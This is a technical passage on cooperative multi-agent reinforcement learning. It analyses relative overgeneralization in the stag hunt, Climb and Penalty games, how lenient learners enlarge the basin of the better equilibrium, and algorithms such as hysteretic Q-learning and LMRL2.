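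Action shadowing is a broader notion than relative overgeneralization. Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, define it for one agent facing the others' current behaviour. The agent's best individual action shadows a joint action if its reward would be lower than the joint action's whatever the others did. If the partner in the stag hunt always hunts hare, for example, hunting hare shadows the joint stag hunt because its reward never exceeds 3. The agent is still right to hunt hare against this partner. Relative overgeneralization is the harmful special case in which the cooperative action's average reward is low because partners are still exploring, and both agents end up at a worse equilibrium than they could have reached.

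Fulda and Ventura prove that cooperative Q-learners behave optimally if each learns a best reply to the others, no action shadows the best joint action, and there is only one best joint action. The problems that arise when these conditions fail need different remedies. A convention, such as keeping the first good action found, can settle a choice between equally good equilibria, but it doesn't help an agent that has already dismissed its part of the best equilibrium.

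### Climb and Penalty

Claus and Boutilier devised two games that have become standard tests for these problems. Both agents receive the reward in the cell their actions select. The numbers below match those in the appendix to Wei and Luke, who set the penalty k in the second game to −10.

| Climb | Column agent plays a | Column agent plays b | Column agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
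| Row agent plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row agent plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

| Penalty | Column agent plays a | Column agent plays b | Column agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays a | 10 | 0 | k |
| Row agent plays b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row agent plays c | k | 0 | 10 |

Climb has two equilibria in which each agent always plays one action: (a, a), which pays 11, and (b, b), which pays 7. Penalty has three: (a, a) and (c, c), which each pay 10, and (b, b), which pays 2 but is safe. Penalty therefore combines miscoordination between the two best equilibria with relative overgeneralization toward the safe one.

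The next table gives the average reward of each action against a partner who picks all three equally often.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, row agent | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Climb, column agent | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| Penalty, k = 0 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Penalty, k = −10 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Penalty, k = −100 | −30 | 0.67 | −30 |

In Climb, the action needed for the best outcome looks worst to the row agent. The column agent ranks b slightly lower than that action, because b earns 0 against c for the column agent but 6 for the row agent. Both agents rate c highest, although (c, c) is not an equilibrium. In Penalty, b looks best when k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier varied k between 0 and −100 and found that learners reached one of the two best equilibria less often as the penalty grew.

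In Climb, learners reach a poor outcome in stages. Claus and Boutilier found that their agents almost certainly settled on (c, c) first. While the column agent plays c, the row agent switches to b because it can earn 6 instead of 5. The column agent then also switches to b, which earns it 7 instead of 6. At (b, b), neither agent gains by switching alone, and one that tries a gets −30.

Action a is the row agent's best choice only if its partner already plays a often enough. If the partner never plays b, it must play a more than 31 per cent of the time. This threshold rises to 47 per cent if the partner plays b in one round out of ten, and to 62.5 per cent if it plays b in one out of five.

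Learners can settle on the worse equilibrium even when they know the payoffs. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which learn the reward in every cell. These agents can know that (a, a) gives a reward of 11, but they value action a by weighting its three rewards by how often the partner has played each action, and early on their estimate is as bad as the independent learner's. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same failure in a small grid on which two agents each choose a position. At the best pair of positions, a partner's slip brings a penalty of 10, while at a worse equilibrium elsewhere on the grid, slips do little harm. Risk-neutral algorithms, which judge actions by their average reward, often end up at the worse one.

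### Why more exploration does not help

Exploring more is the usual remedy for a single agent stuck on a mediocre action, but in a repeated game it also adds noise to the other agents' rewards. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) call this the alter-exploration problem in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. If n agents each explore independently with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1, this happens in 19 per cent of rounds with two agents and 41 per cent with five.

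In Climb one can calculate what this noise does. Suppose both agents are ε-greedy, explore at the same constant rate and have accurate estimates of their average rewards. Starting from (c, c), they end up as follows:

| Exploration rate ε | Row agent favours | Column agent favours | Reward when neither explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | b | b | 7 |
| 8% to 12% | b | c | 6 |
| Above 12% | c | c | 5 |

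More exploration makes the outcome worse. A column agent that plays b loses 30 whenever its partner tries a, and once this happens often enough, c is the better choice even though b has the higher payoff when nobody explores. No exploration rate makes a the best reply to a partner that favours b or c. Two agents that already favour a stay there as long as ε is below 52 per cent, but exploring more does not move agents to a from b or c. When ε is 1, each agent's partner plays at random, as in the averages above, so each agent rates c highest.

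Softmax learners in the stag hunt also have difficulty reaching the better equilibrium at high temperatures. Wei and Luke cite Wiegand's finding that relative overgeneralization can lead players to a poor outcome even when they choose actions very randomly.

Claus and Boutilier argue that both independent and joint-action learners almost surely settle at an equilibrium if they explore less and less over time, keep trying every action, and have learning rates that shrink suitably. They do not show which equilibrium the learners reach. Their argument also relies on exploration becoming rare enough for one agent to switch actions while the other stays put. By then the agents learn slowly, so each step towards an equilibrium can take a long time.

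The schedule for reducing exploration can also determine whether learners reach the better equilibrium. Matignon and colleagues had ordinary Q-learners with softmax choice play Penalty with k = −100, using 1,000 runs of 3,000 rounds per setting. The temperature started at 5,000 and shrank by a constant factor each round.

| Factor per round | Runs that found a best joint action |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
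| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

With a decay factor of 0.9, the temperature drops below 1 after about 81 rounds, before the agents have learned much. With 0.998, the temperature is still about 12 when the run ends, higher than the best reward in the game, so the agents are still choosing quite randomly. The useful range is narrow, and Matignon and colleagues stress that finding it requires knowledge of the task. In Climb, even a tuned schedule rarely led ordinary Q-learners to (a, a). Lenient learners instead change the average by leaving out some of the low rewards.

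### How much depends on the learning rule

For a single population, the rules that Golman and Page compared give the same basins of attraction in symmetric games with two actions, because the share playing a given action can only rise or fall and the rules agree on the direction. With two agents, the relative speeds at which they change also matter. Under best-response dynamics, each agent moves straight towards its current best reply. A stag hunter and a hesitant partner therefore each move towards the other's current preference, and the outcome depends on whose probability of hunting stag crosses two thirds first.

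| Learning rule | Boundary in the stag hunt | Share of starts that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | Arc of an ellipse | 26% |
| Gradient ascent | Straight line x + y = 4/3 | 22% |
| Best-response dynamics | Two straight segments, (½, 1) to (⅔, ⅔) to (1, ½) | 17% |

Most starting points in the square lead to Hare under all three rules. With a third action, however, the rule can determine the outcome from almost every starting point, even for a single population. Golman and Page prove this with a family of games in which N is a large number. The table shows the row action's payoff against each column action.

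| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| 2 | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone playing action 1 is an equilibrium with a payoff of 1, and everyone playing action 2 is an equilibrium with a payoff of 2. Against most mixtures, action 3 is the best reply because the other two have negative expected payoffs. Under best-response dynamics, the population moves towards action 3, and the shares of actions 1 and 2 shrink by the same proportion. Action 1 continues to have a negative expected payoff because some players still choose action 2. Once almost nobody plays action 1, action 2 has a positive expected payoff and spreads until the population reaches the better equilibrium.

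Under the replicator equation, an action's share grows whenever its payoff is above the average, even if it is not the best action. Action 2 does so badly against action 1 that it greatly lowers the average. Action 1's payoff is also negative at first, but much less so, so its share grows while action 2 disappears, and the population ends at the worse equilibrium. The two rules lead to different outcomes wherever actions 1 and 2 each have a share above 1/N. For N = 100, that is at least 96 per cent of all starting mixtures.

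The replicator equation sometimes reaches the better equilibrium when best-response dynamics do not. Golman and Page extend the stag hunt to four actions: a safe one, a cooperative one, a predatory one, and one that falls victim to the predator. Under best-response dynamics, the population first moves towards the predatory action. By the time the victims have become rare, so have the cooperators, and the safe action takes over. Under the replicator equation, the predator's gains and the victim's losses cancel in the average payoff, so they do not hold cooperation back, and cooperation takes over from almost any starting point when N is large.

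The two rules can disagree this completely only if the best reply at the start is misleading, meaning that it almost never belongs to an equilibrium that attracts learners robustly. Action c is similarly misleading in Climb. The extreme cases also need rewards that grow without limit, and Golman and Page concede that their three-action games are unlikely to arise in the real world. In a three-action coordination game that Haruvy and Stahl used in experiments with people, the two rules disagreed only on a small fraction of starting mixtures.

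## How does leniency enlarge the basin of the better equilibrium?

In Climb, the action that both agents must choose for the best outcome has the lowest average reward for the row agent, because the average includes every failed attempt to coordinate. Lenient learners ignore most of these failures by collecting several rewards for an action and keeping only the highest. The number of rewards they collect per action is the degree of leniency, κ. An agent with κ = 1 ignores no rewards, so it is an ordinary learner.

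### Judging a candidate by its best partner

The idea comes from cooperative coevolution, where a candidate action's score depends on the partners it meets. In 2005 work on lenience, Panait and colleagues illustrate how the scoring method matters with a game in which two agents each pick a number between 0 and 64. The shared reward has a broad peak of 950 where both pick 16, and a narrow peak of 1,050 where both pick 48. Against a partner who picks at random, choosing 16 brings about 877 on average and choosing 48 about 846. If each choice is scored by the best reward it could bring, 48 scores higher, at 1,050 to 950.

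An agent cannot observe the best possible reward for an action, but it can try the action with several partners and keep the highest reward. Panait and colleagues plotted scores for every action against random partners. Averages of 5 or 20 rewards were noisy and did not preserve the correct ranking of actions, while the maximum of 20 came close to the ideal curve. The maximum helped much less once the partner had settled near the broad peak, because the partner then rarely chose the actions near 48 that would have given good results.

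They then ran a coevolutionary algorithm on the game 250 times per setting. Each population held 32 of 1,024 possible actions, and every run had the same budget of 17,600 rewards, so more partners per candidate meant fewer generations.

| Partners per candidate | Average final reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 960 |
| 2 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,031 |
| 8 | 1,042 |
| 10 | 1,042 |
| 10 for five rounds of scoring, then 2 | 1,047 |

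With one partner, about one run in ten seems to have found the higher peak, judging by the average and spread of the results. Beyond eight partners, the extra accuracy no longer made up for the lost generations. The best setting used many partners early, when they are most informative, and few later. It also beat every fixed number of partners on a second, smoother problem, though by a small fraction of a point in 1,000.

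The theory assumes random partners, but the algorithm in this experiment always included the other population's best action from the previous generation and picked the others by a small contest. Panait and colleagues note that these contests may have reduced the benefit of using several partners later in a run, because they can make a population seem more settled than it is.

### The chance that the best of κ rewards is a given one

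To put leniency into the replicator equation, one needs the average of the best of κ rewards. Suppose the row agent plays action i κ times while the partner's policy y stays the same. The best reward is at most aᵢⱼ only if all κ rewards are. Let Lᵢⱼ be the probability that a single reward is at most aᵢⱼ, which is the sum of yₖ over all partner actions k with aᵢₖ ≤ aᵢⱼ. Let Sᵢⱼ be the probability that a single reward is strictly smaller. Then the best of κ rewards equals aᵢⱼ with probability

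Lᵢⱼ^κ − Sᵢⱼ^κ

If several partner actions give the same reward, they share this probability in proportion to how often the partner plays them. The lenient payoff of action i is therefore

uᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ (Lᵢⱼ^κ − Sᵢⱼ^κ) / (Lᵢⱼ − Sᵢⱼ)

With κ = 1, the fraction equals 1, so the formula gives the ordinary average. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* gives the same formula for coevolution, with N partners in place of κ rewards.

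In Climb, the row agent's action b pays −30, 7 or 6 depending on the partner's action. If the partner picks each action a third of the time, the best of three rewards is −30 with probability 1/27. It is at most 6 with probability 8/27, so it is exactly 6 with probability 7/27 and 7 with probability 19/27. The lenient payoff, which is the expected best of the three rewards, is (−30 + 42 + 133)/27, or 5.37, while the ordinary average is −5.67.

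The replicator equation keeps its form, dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū), but uᵢ and ū now come from lenient payoffs, so ū is higher than what the agent actually earns whenever the partner's choices still vary. *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners in Multiagent Systems* (Tuyls, 2007) made this change in the equation for Q-learners, and Panait and colleagues published a longer treatment in 2008 that also covers cooperative coevolution. For softmax Q-learners, the lenient payoffs replace the average rewards in the selection term of the selection-mutation equation. Leniency does not change the exploration term, which does not depend on rewards.

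In *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents* (2013), the payoff term for two-action games is a straight line in the partner's probability of playing a given action, and the type of game depends on where that line crosses zero. Leniency turns the line into a curve and moves the point where it crosses zero.

### The stag hunt with forgiving hunters

A stag hunter earns 4 if its partner also hunts stag and 1 otherwise. The best of κ attempts is 1 only if the partner hunted hare every time, which happens with probability (1 − y)^κ. Hunting stag is therefore worth 4 − 3(1 − y)^κ to a lenient agent, and hunting hare is still worth 3. Stag looks better once

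y > 1 − 3^(−1/κ)

The trust that an agent needs in its partner is two thirds for κ = 1 and roughly 1.1/κ for large κ, where doubling the degree of leniency about halves it.

The learning equations become

dx/dt = x (1 − x) [1 − 3(1 − x̃)^κ], with x̃ = y

and the same for y with the roles exchanged. Dividing one by the other and integrating works as before. Along every path, the difference between

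2 ln x + ln(1 − x) + 3 [(1 − x) + (1 − x)²/2 + … + (1 − x)^(κ−1)/(κ − 1)]

and the same expression in y stays constant. The basin boundary is the curve, apart from the diagonal, on which the two expressions are equal. The table gives the area above it.

| Degree of leniency κ | Partner's required probability of stag | Share of starts that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.423 | 58% |
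| 3 | 0.307 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.197 | 86% |
| 25 | 0.043 | 99% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few rewards. Two ordinary learners (κ = 1) that start undecided, at (½, ½), drift to hare, but two learners with κ = 2 drift to stag.

Leniency shrinks the hare basin but never eliminates it. If the partner always hunts hare, all κ attempts at stag earn a reward of 1, and a lenient agent learns to hunt hare like any other agent. In any game, once the partner always plays one action, the agent's κ rewards for a given reply are identical, leaving no lower ones to ignore. Leniency therefore doesn't change the outcomes in which each agent always plays one action, only which starting points lead to them.

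Leniency enlarges the basin but lowers agents' rewards while they learn. Suppose both agents hunt stag 30 per cent of the time and κ is 5. Each estimates that hunting stag is worth about 3.5 and moves towards it, although it currently earns an average of 1.9 a round against 3 for hare. The loss is temporary because the partner is also moving towards stag.

Leniency also changes what exploration does. Ordinary Q-learners in the stag hunt with a temperature above about 0.32 have a single resting point on the hare side, and at τ = 1 they hunt stag only 20 per cent of the time. With κ = 2, the resting points satisfy

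1 − 3(1 − x)² = τ ln(x/(1 − x))

At τ = 1 there is one resting point, at which both agents hunt stag 66 per cent of the time. A resting point on the hare side exists only below τ ≈ 0.67. A lenient pair that starts at a high temperature and cools slowly therefore follows the first resting point to the stag equilibrium, whereas ordinary learners on the same schedule end up at the hare equilibrium. The outcomes differ because, when its partner picks at random, an agent with κ = 2 estimates stag's payoff at 3.25, while an ordinary learner estimates it at only 2.5.

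*Multi-agent learning dynamics* (Bloembergen, 2015) combines leniency with FAQ-learning. In experiments on repeated games and on networks of agents, leniency improved coordination in the stag hunt.

### Climb and Penalty

Climb is harder because its penalties are larger and its third action attracts both agents. The table gives each action's lenient payoff against a partner who picks all three actions equally often. Action a has the same payoff for both agents.

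| κ | a, either agent | b, row agent | c, row agent | b, column agent | c, column agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 6.63 | 5.37 | 3.52 | 3.81 | 5.52 |
| 5 | 9.43 | 6.72 | 4.34 | 5.95 | 5.85 |

At κ = 2 the row agent rates a and c equally, but the column agent still prefers c by a wide margin. At κ = 3 both agents rate a highest. As κ grows further, each action's payoff approaches the largest reward that action can bring, which is 11 for a.

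How actions rank against a random partner does not determine where learning ends, because the partner soon stops choosing at random. Two ordinary learners that start by picking all three actions equally often end at (b, b), with a payoff of 7. With κ = 2, the replicator equation leads from the same start to (a, a), even though neither agent has a clear initial reason to prefer a. The column agent quickly gives up b, its worst action. The row agent then no longer risks −30 by playing a, so it moves towards a and the column agent follows.

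Leniency helps less with escaping from (b, b). Suppose the partner plays only a and b. An ordinary learner prefers a if the partner plays it more than 47 per cent of the time. This threshold is 46 per cent at κ = 2, 44 at κ = 3 and still 36 at κ = 5. It falls to 9 per cent at κ = 25. The improvement is small at first because leniency also raises the agent's estimate of b, which pays −30 when the partner plays a. A lenient agent ignores those losses as well as the losses from a. In the stag hunt, hare had no losses to ignore, so leniency favoured only stag.

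In Penalty, where the agents receive k if one plays a and the other c, both of these actions look better than b against a random partner as long as

k > −8 (3^κ − 2^κ)

The limit is −8 for an ordinary learner, −40 for κ = 2 and −152 for κ = 3, so keeping the best of three rewards is enough to overcome a penalty of 100.

Penalty has a second difficulty, the choice between two equally good outcomes, and leniency can make this one worse. The simplest case is the game in which two agents earn 10 if they choose the same of two actions and nothing otherwise. Let y be the partner's probability of choosing the first action. To a lenient agent, the first action looks better than the second by

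10 [y^κ − (1 − y)^κ]

If the partner chooses the first action 60 per cent of the time, the first action's advantage in expected best payoff over κ plays is 2 for κ = 1 and κ = 2, about 0.7 for κ = 5 and about 0.00003 for κ = 25. The line x + y = 1 still divides the two basins, but very lenient agents near the middle hardly change their strategies, because both actions have paid 10 at least once in almost every batch of 25.

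For softmax Q-learners, the slowdown can leave the pair stuck at (½, ½). They move away from this point towards one of the actions only if τ is below 5κ/2^(κ−1). That limit is 5 for κ = 1, about 1.6 for κ = 5 and less than 0.00001 for κ = 25. Above it, exploration outweighs the small difference in lenient payoffs, so the agents keep choosing both actions equally often and earn 5 a round on average, half of what they would get by coordinating. This is a reason to reduce leniency during learning, as the practical algorithms do.

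### A guarantee of convergence

In 2008, Panait and colleagues used the lenient equations to study when learning is certain to reach the best outcome and to draw the basins of attraction in two benchmark coordination games. They concluded that leniency makes the best outcome more likely by giving agents more accurate information about what their actions can achieve.

*Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes their convergence result for coevolution, which applies to two infinitely large populations that share one payoff table. Each candidate's score is the highest of N rewards it earns with randomly chosen partners. The populations change by tournament selection without mutation: H candidates are compared, and the one with the highest score reproduces. For any ε > 0, the populations converge to the best joint action with probability at least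 1 − ε if N is large enough. Since the model is deterministic once it has started, ε is an upper limit on the probability of a starting mixture from which the populations fail to converge to that action.

An earlier proof by Panait covers the limiting case in which every candidate meets all possible partners and keeps its best reward. It assumes that the best joint action is unique. The best candidate then always scores highest and wins every tournament it enters. With tournaments of H candidates, a share of x in one generation becomes 1 − (1 − x)^H in the next. With tournaments of two, a share of 10 per cent grows to 19, 34, 57, 81 and 97 per cent over the next five generations.

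Tournament selection uses only the ranking of the scores, so the model can also handle games with negative scores, such as Climb. The more common rule in these models, which multiplies each candidate's share by its score and divides by the average score, makes no sense for such games.

With a finite N the ranking can be wrong, and the theorem needs N to be large enough to make this rare. A short calculation for Climb shows how it works, and it applies to the replicator equation as well. Suppose the partner plays a with a probability of at least δ. Out of κ rewards for a, at least one is 11 unless the partner avoided a every time, so the lenient payoff of a is at least 11 − 41(1 − δ)^κ. No other action can ever pay more than 7. Action a therefore ranks first whenever

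(1 − δ)^κ < 4/41

whatever else the partner does. If this holds for both agents, both play a more often, which keeps the condition true, and they converge to (a, a).

If every mixture of the three actions is equally likely as a starting policy, the chance that an agent initially plays action a with probability at least δ is (1 − δ)², and the chance that both agents do so is (1 − δ)⁴. The basin of the best outcome in Climb therefore covers at least a fraction (4/41)^(4/κ) of all starting policies.

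| κ | Guaranteed share of starts that lead to (a, a) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 182 | 95% |

These figures are lower bounds, and the real basins are larger. In the stag hunt, the same argument guarantees 33 per cent at κ = 2 and 64 per cent at κ = 5, while the actual figures are 58 and 86. As in the theorem, the guarantee improves with κ but never reaches 100 per cent, and the last few per cent require large increases in κ. The optimum must also be unique. In Penalty, a and c both reach 10, and no amount of leniency makes one rank above the other.

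*Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* extends the theorem from two populations to any number. The required N can become very large, however, because an agent now gets a good reward only when several partners choose well at the same time. If ten agents each play their part of the best joint action half the time, a given agent's nine partners all do so in one round out of 512 on average. The agent would need about 355 attempts for an even chance of seeing the best reward at least once.

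The experiments in the same work show that leniency requires more evaluations. They use an algorithm that treats each of 100 bits as a separate learner and scores each value of a bit by the best of several complete strings. On a simple task, counting ones, more partners improved the result modestly but considerably increased the number of evaluations per generation. On a task that rewards only unbroken runs of correct five-bit blocks, the algorithm got stuck below the optimum with eight partners. It reached the optimum once its distributions moved in smaller steps, though it still used many more evaluations than a standard competitor. The theorem does not cover these smaller steps.

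*Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2010) concludes that cooperative coevolutionary algorithms reach the global optimum "if properly set and if given enough resources".

### Leniency or the learning algorithm?

Panait and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2008, after comparing models of coevolution and Q-learning. They claimed that the choice of learning algorithm had an insignificant effect on performance, which depended mainly on how lenient the agents were. The table shows a test in the stag hunt with learning rules that differ more than those two. Each rule uses the lenient payoffs in place of the average rewards, and the figures are the share of starting points that lead to stag.

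| Learning rule | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 26% | 58% | 73% | 86% |
| Gradient ascent | 22% | 60% | 79% | 91% |
| Best-response dynamics | 17% | 69% | 86% | 95% |

Leniency affects the size of the basin more than the learning rule does here. Raising κ from 1 to 5 enlarges the basin of the better equilibrium by 60 to 78 percentage points, whichever rule the agents use, while changing the rule at a given κ shifts it by at most 13 points. The rule still matters, though, and leniency reverses the ranking. Best-response dynamics, in which agents head straight for the action that currently looks best, do worst for ordinary learners and best for lenient ones, because moving fast towards that action helps only when the estimates aren't misleading.

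Among three-action games, the ones that Golman and Page constructed are the hardest test, because the replicator equation and best-response dynamics lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point. In their example with N = 100, action 2 belongs to the better equilibrium but loses nearly a million against action 1. That single loss dominates its average payoff, which causes the two rules to disagree. With κ = 25 and all three actions equally common, the loss counts only if all 25 partners play action 1, which has a probability of about one in 850 billion. Action 2 then looks worth 2, action 1 about 1 and action 3 nothing, so both rules lead to the better equilibrium.

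The claim covers where learning ends from a typical start, but not how fast it gets there or how much agents explore. The Q-learners that stayed undecided at κ = 25 would have coordinated as replicator learners, given enough time and any initial preference for one action, so their failure to coordinate was due to the learning algorithm.

### What the equations leave out

The lenient payoff is an average over infinitely many batches of κ rewards. An infinite population supplies these batches all at once. A single learner approximates the average only if its steps are so small that its policy and its partner's barely change while it collects a batch. Waiting for κ rewards before each update also slows learning by a factor of κ. This slowdown doesn't appear in the equations because they measure time in updates. In the stag hunt, the paths for κ = 25 take 25 times as many rounds per unit of time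 as those for κ = 1.

Infinite populations also never lose an action. In a finite population, the partners with which a good action earns a high reward can die out. Every reward then comes from the wrong partners, so taking the best of them doesn't help, however many there are. An agent has much the same problem when its partner has almost stopped trying its half of the best joint action. In the theory, such cases form a thin strip of bad starting points along the edge of the square, but a real learner can start well outside that strip and drift into it by bad luck.

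The rewards in these calculations depend only on the two actions, so a low reward always means that the partner chose badly. If rewards also vary by chance, the best of κ rewards reflects luck as well as coordination, and an action with a rare large reward can outrank a better one. The theorem also assumes that both agents receive the same reward, and every basin in this section assumes that both are equally lenient. In the stag hunt, a lenient agent accepts 1.9 a round because its partner will soon hunt stag too. An ordinary learner in the partner's place would see stag hunted only 30 per cent of the time and move towards hare.

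## Does leniency work for agents that learn from samples and random rewards?

If rewards vary by chance, a learner that keeps only the best of κ rewards can mistake luck for coordination. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 6 and another gives 10 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the partner does. The second action gives 5 on average. But the better of two tries is 10 three times out of four, so an agent with κ = 2 values the second action at 7.5 and prefers it to the first.

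In the stag hunt, this mistake can cancel everything leniency gains. Suppose hare gives a reward of 6 or 0 with equal probability instead of a certain 3. Ordinary learners with small steps respond only to the average, so about 26 per cent of starting policies still lead them to stag. Agents with κ = 2 value hare at 4.5, more than stag's maximum reward of 4, so they end up hunting hare from every starting policy inside the square. When hare gave a certain 3, the same degree of leniency led 58 per cent of starting policies to stag.

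An independent learner cannot tell from a single low reward whether its partner or chance caused it. The two causes become easier to distinguish over time, because partners explore less as they learn while the rewards stay just as random. The usual solution is therefore to ignore low rewards early and count them later, so that the estimates end up close to the true averages. Learning rules differ in how they do this, and two of the best known treat low rewards the same way throughout learning.

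### Rules that never or only slowly lower an estimate

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed distributed Q-learning, in which an action's Q-value is the highest reward it has ever produced. To settle ties, the agent keeps its current action until another has a higher Q-value. In Penalty, where (a, a) and (c, c) both give a reward of 10, two such agents stay with whichever they find first. If rewards are fixed, agents that follow both rules eventually learn the best joint action.

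Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat tested the first rule without the second in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*. In the Penalty game with k = −100, the agents ended at a best joint action in 50.6 per cent of runs, about what one would expect if each agent rated a and c equally and picked one at random. The 2012 survey by Matignon and colleagues reported 100 per cent with both rules. Neither rule helps when rewards are random, because an action that has yielded a reward of 10 once keeps a Q-value of 10 forever.

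Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise. It uses a step size α for rewards above the current estimate and a smaller one, β, for rewards below it:

Q → Q + α (r − Q) if r ≥ Q

Q → Q + β (r − Q) if r < Q

With β = α this is ordinary Q-learning, and with β = 0 the estimate never falls. With small steps, the Q-value of the gamble between 10 and 0 settles at 10α/(α + β), where the upward and downward moves cancel. For the common settings α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, this is 9.1. The learner prefers the sure 6 only if β is more than two thirds of α.

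Climb, by contrast, needs a β much smaller than α. Against a partner that picks all three actions equally often, both hysteretic learners rate action a highest only if β is less than one seventh of α. No fixed ratio passes both tests, so none suits a game that combines large coordination penalties with random rewards.

Two variants of Climb, devised by Kapetanakis and Kudenko, combine the two difficulties. In the partly random version, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 instead of 7. In the fully random version, every cell has two equally likely rewards, whose average is the reward in the original game:

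| Fully random Climb | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 or 10 | 5 or −65 | 8 or −8 |
| b | 5 or −65 | 14 or 0 | 12 or 0 |
| c | 5 or −5 | 5 or −5 | 10 or 0 |

An agent that judges actions by their highest reward prefers b in both variants. Taking the best of a fixed number of rewards doesn't help either. In the partly random variant, a row agent facing a random partner ranks b above a at every degree of leniency.

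In *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, hysteretic learners found the best joint action of the original Climb game in 99.5 per cent of 3,000 runs, against 12.1 per cent for ordinary Q-learners. In the 2012 survey, their success rate fell from 100 per cent in the original game to 82 per cent in the partly random version and zero in the fully random version. Randomness did less damage in a pursuit game where two predators had to corner a randomly moving prey. Hysteretic learners did as well there as a central learner that controlled both predators, while distributed Q-learners did worse.

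### The original lenient learner

The lenient Q-learner that Panait and colleagues presented in 2006 changes its attitude to low rewards as it gains experience. It stores a Q-value and a leniency temperature T for each action, and all temperatures start at 500. In each round the agent

- picks an action by the softmax rule, using the lowest of its leniency temperatures as the exploration temperature τ,
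- receives a reward r and multiplies the chosen action's T by 0.995,
- moves the action's Q-value 5 per cent of the way towards r if r is at least as high as the Q-value, and otherwise does so only with probability 0.01 + 2.5^(−2T).

At T = 500 this probability is practically 1 per cent, and it is still about 1 per cent after an agent has used an action 1,000 times. It passes one half after roughly 1,430 uses and reaches 84 per cent after 1,700. Because the probability depends on how often the agent has used that particular action, an agent can be strict about an action it knows well and lenient about one it has rarely tried.

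Panait and colleagues show this in a run of fully random Climb. Both agents first value b at about 14, its best reward, so they play it often. They overestimate b for a long time, but playing it lowers its temperature, so its zero rewards begin to affect its Q-value, which sinks towards the true average of 7. The agents then try other actions again. Action a still has a high temperature, so its Q-value responds mostly to high rewards, and both agents start to prefer it. Mismatches and their penalties become rarer, and the estimate for a ends up accurate.

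With the same settings for all four games and 7,500 rounds per run, the learners found a best joint action in 99.2 per cent of runs in Climb, 100 per cent in Penalty, 99.9 per cent in partly random Climb and 93.5 per cent in fully random Climb. The strongest competing method at the time was the frequency maximum Q-value heuristic (FMQ), which favours actions that often bring their highest reward. It reached about 40 per cent in fully random Climb, even after Panait and colleagues had tuned its settings extensively.

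### A lenient learner that follows the equation

Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls (2011), in *Empirical and Theoretical Support for Lenient Learning*, stayed much closer to the replicator model. Their lenient FAQ-learner collects κ rewards for an action and uses the highest in the FAQ update, which divides the step size by the action's probability. The degree of leniency κ stays fixed.

They compared this rule with plain lenient Q-learning, which also keeps the best of κ rewards but does not correct for how often the agent plays an action. Both played the stag hunt from low, neutral and high initial Q-values. The paths of lenient Q-learning deviated considerably from the lenient replicator arrows, in ways that depended on the initial values, while those of lenient FAQ-learning followed the arrows from all three. Two lenient FAQ-learners also had a visibly larger stag basin than two ordinary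 ones, as the theory predicts.

The tests used fixed rewards, so they do not address the main objection. Because κ does not decrease, learners that follow the model closely also have its weakness. If hare paid 6 or 0 at random, two lenient FAQ-learners with κ = 2 and a low exploration temperature would learn to choose hare, as the model predicts.

### LMRL2

Wei and Luke revised the 2006 learner and called it Lenient Multiagent Reinforcement Learning 2, or LMRL2. Every action starts with a leniency temperature of 50. To choose an action, the agent averages the temperatures of all its actions. If the average is at least 2, the agent makes a softmax choice with that average as the exploration temperature. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. With three actions, the average can fall below 2 only if every temperature is below 6, so the agent must try each action at least 423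 times before it stops exploring. The 2006 learner had no such safeguard because its exploration depended only on the lowest temperature.

After playing an action, the agent multiplies that action's temperature by 0.995, as before. It moves the Q-value a tenth of the way towards a reward that is at least as high, and towards a lower one only with probability

p = 1 − exp(−1/(θT))

where θ sets how long leniency lasts. The table gives the value of θ that Wei and Luke chose for each of four repeated games, and what it implies.

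| Game | θ | Chance of accepting a low reward at the start | Uses of an action until the chance is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1 | 1 in 50 | 710 |
| Fully random Climb | 10 | 1 in 500 | 1,170 |
| Partly random Climb | 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2,090 |
| Climb | 10,000,000 | 1 in 500 million | 3,920 |

Across the three versions of Climb, leniency had to end sooner when rewards were more random. The setting for the fully random version is close to the 1,430 uses built into the 2006 learner.

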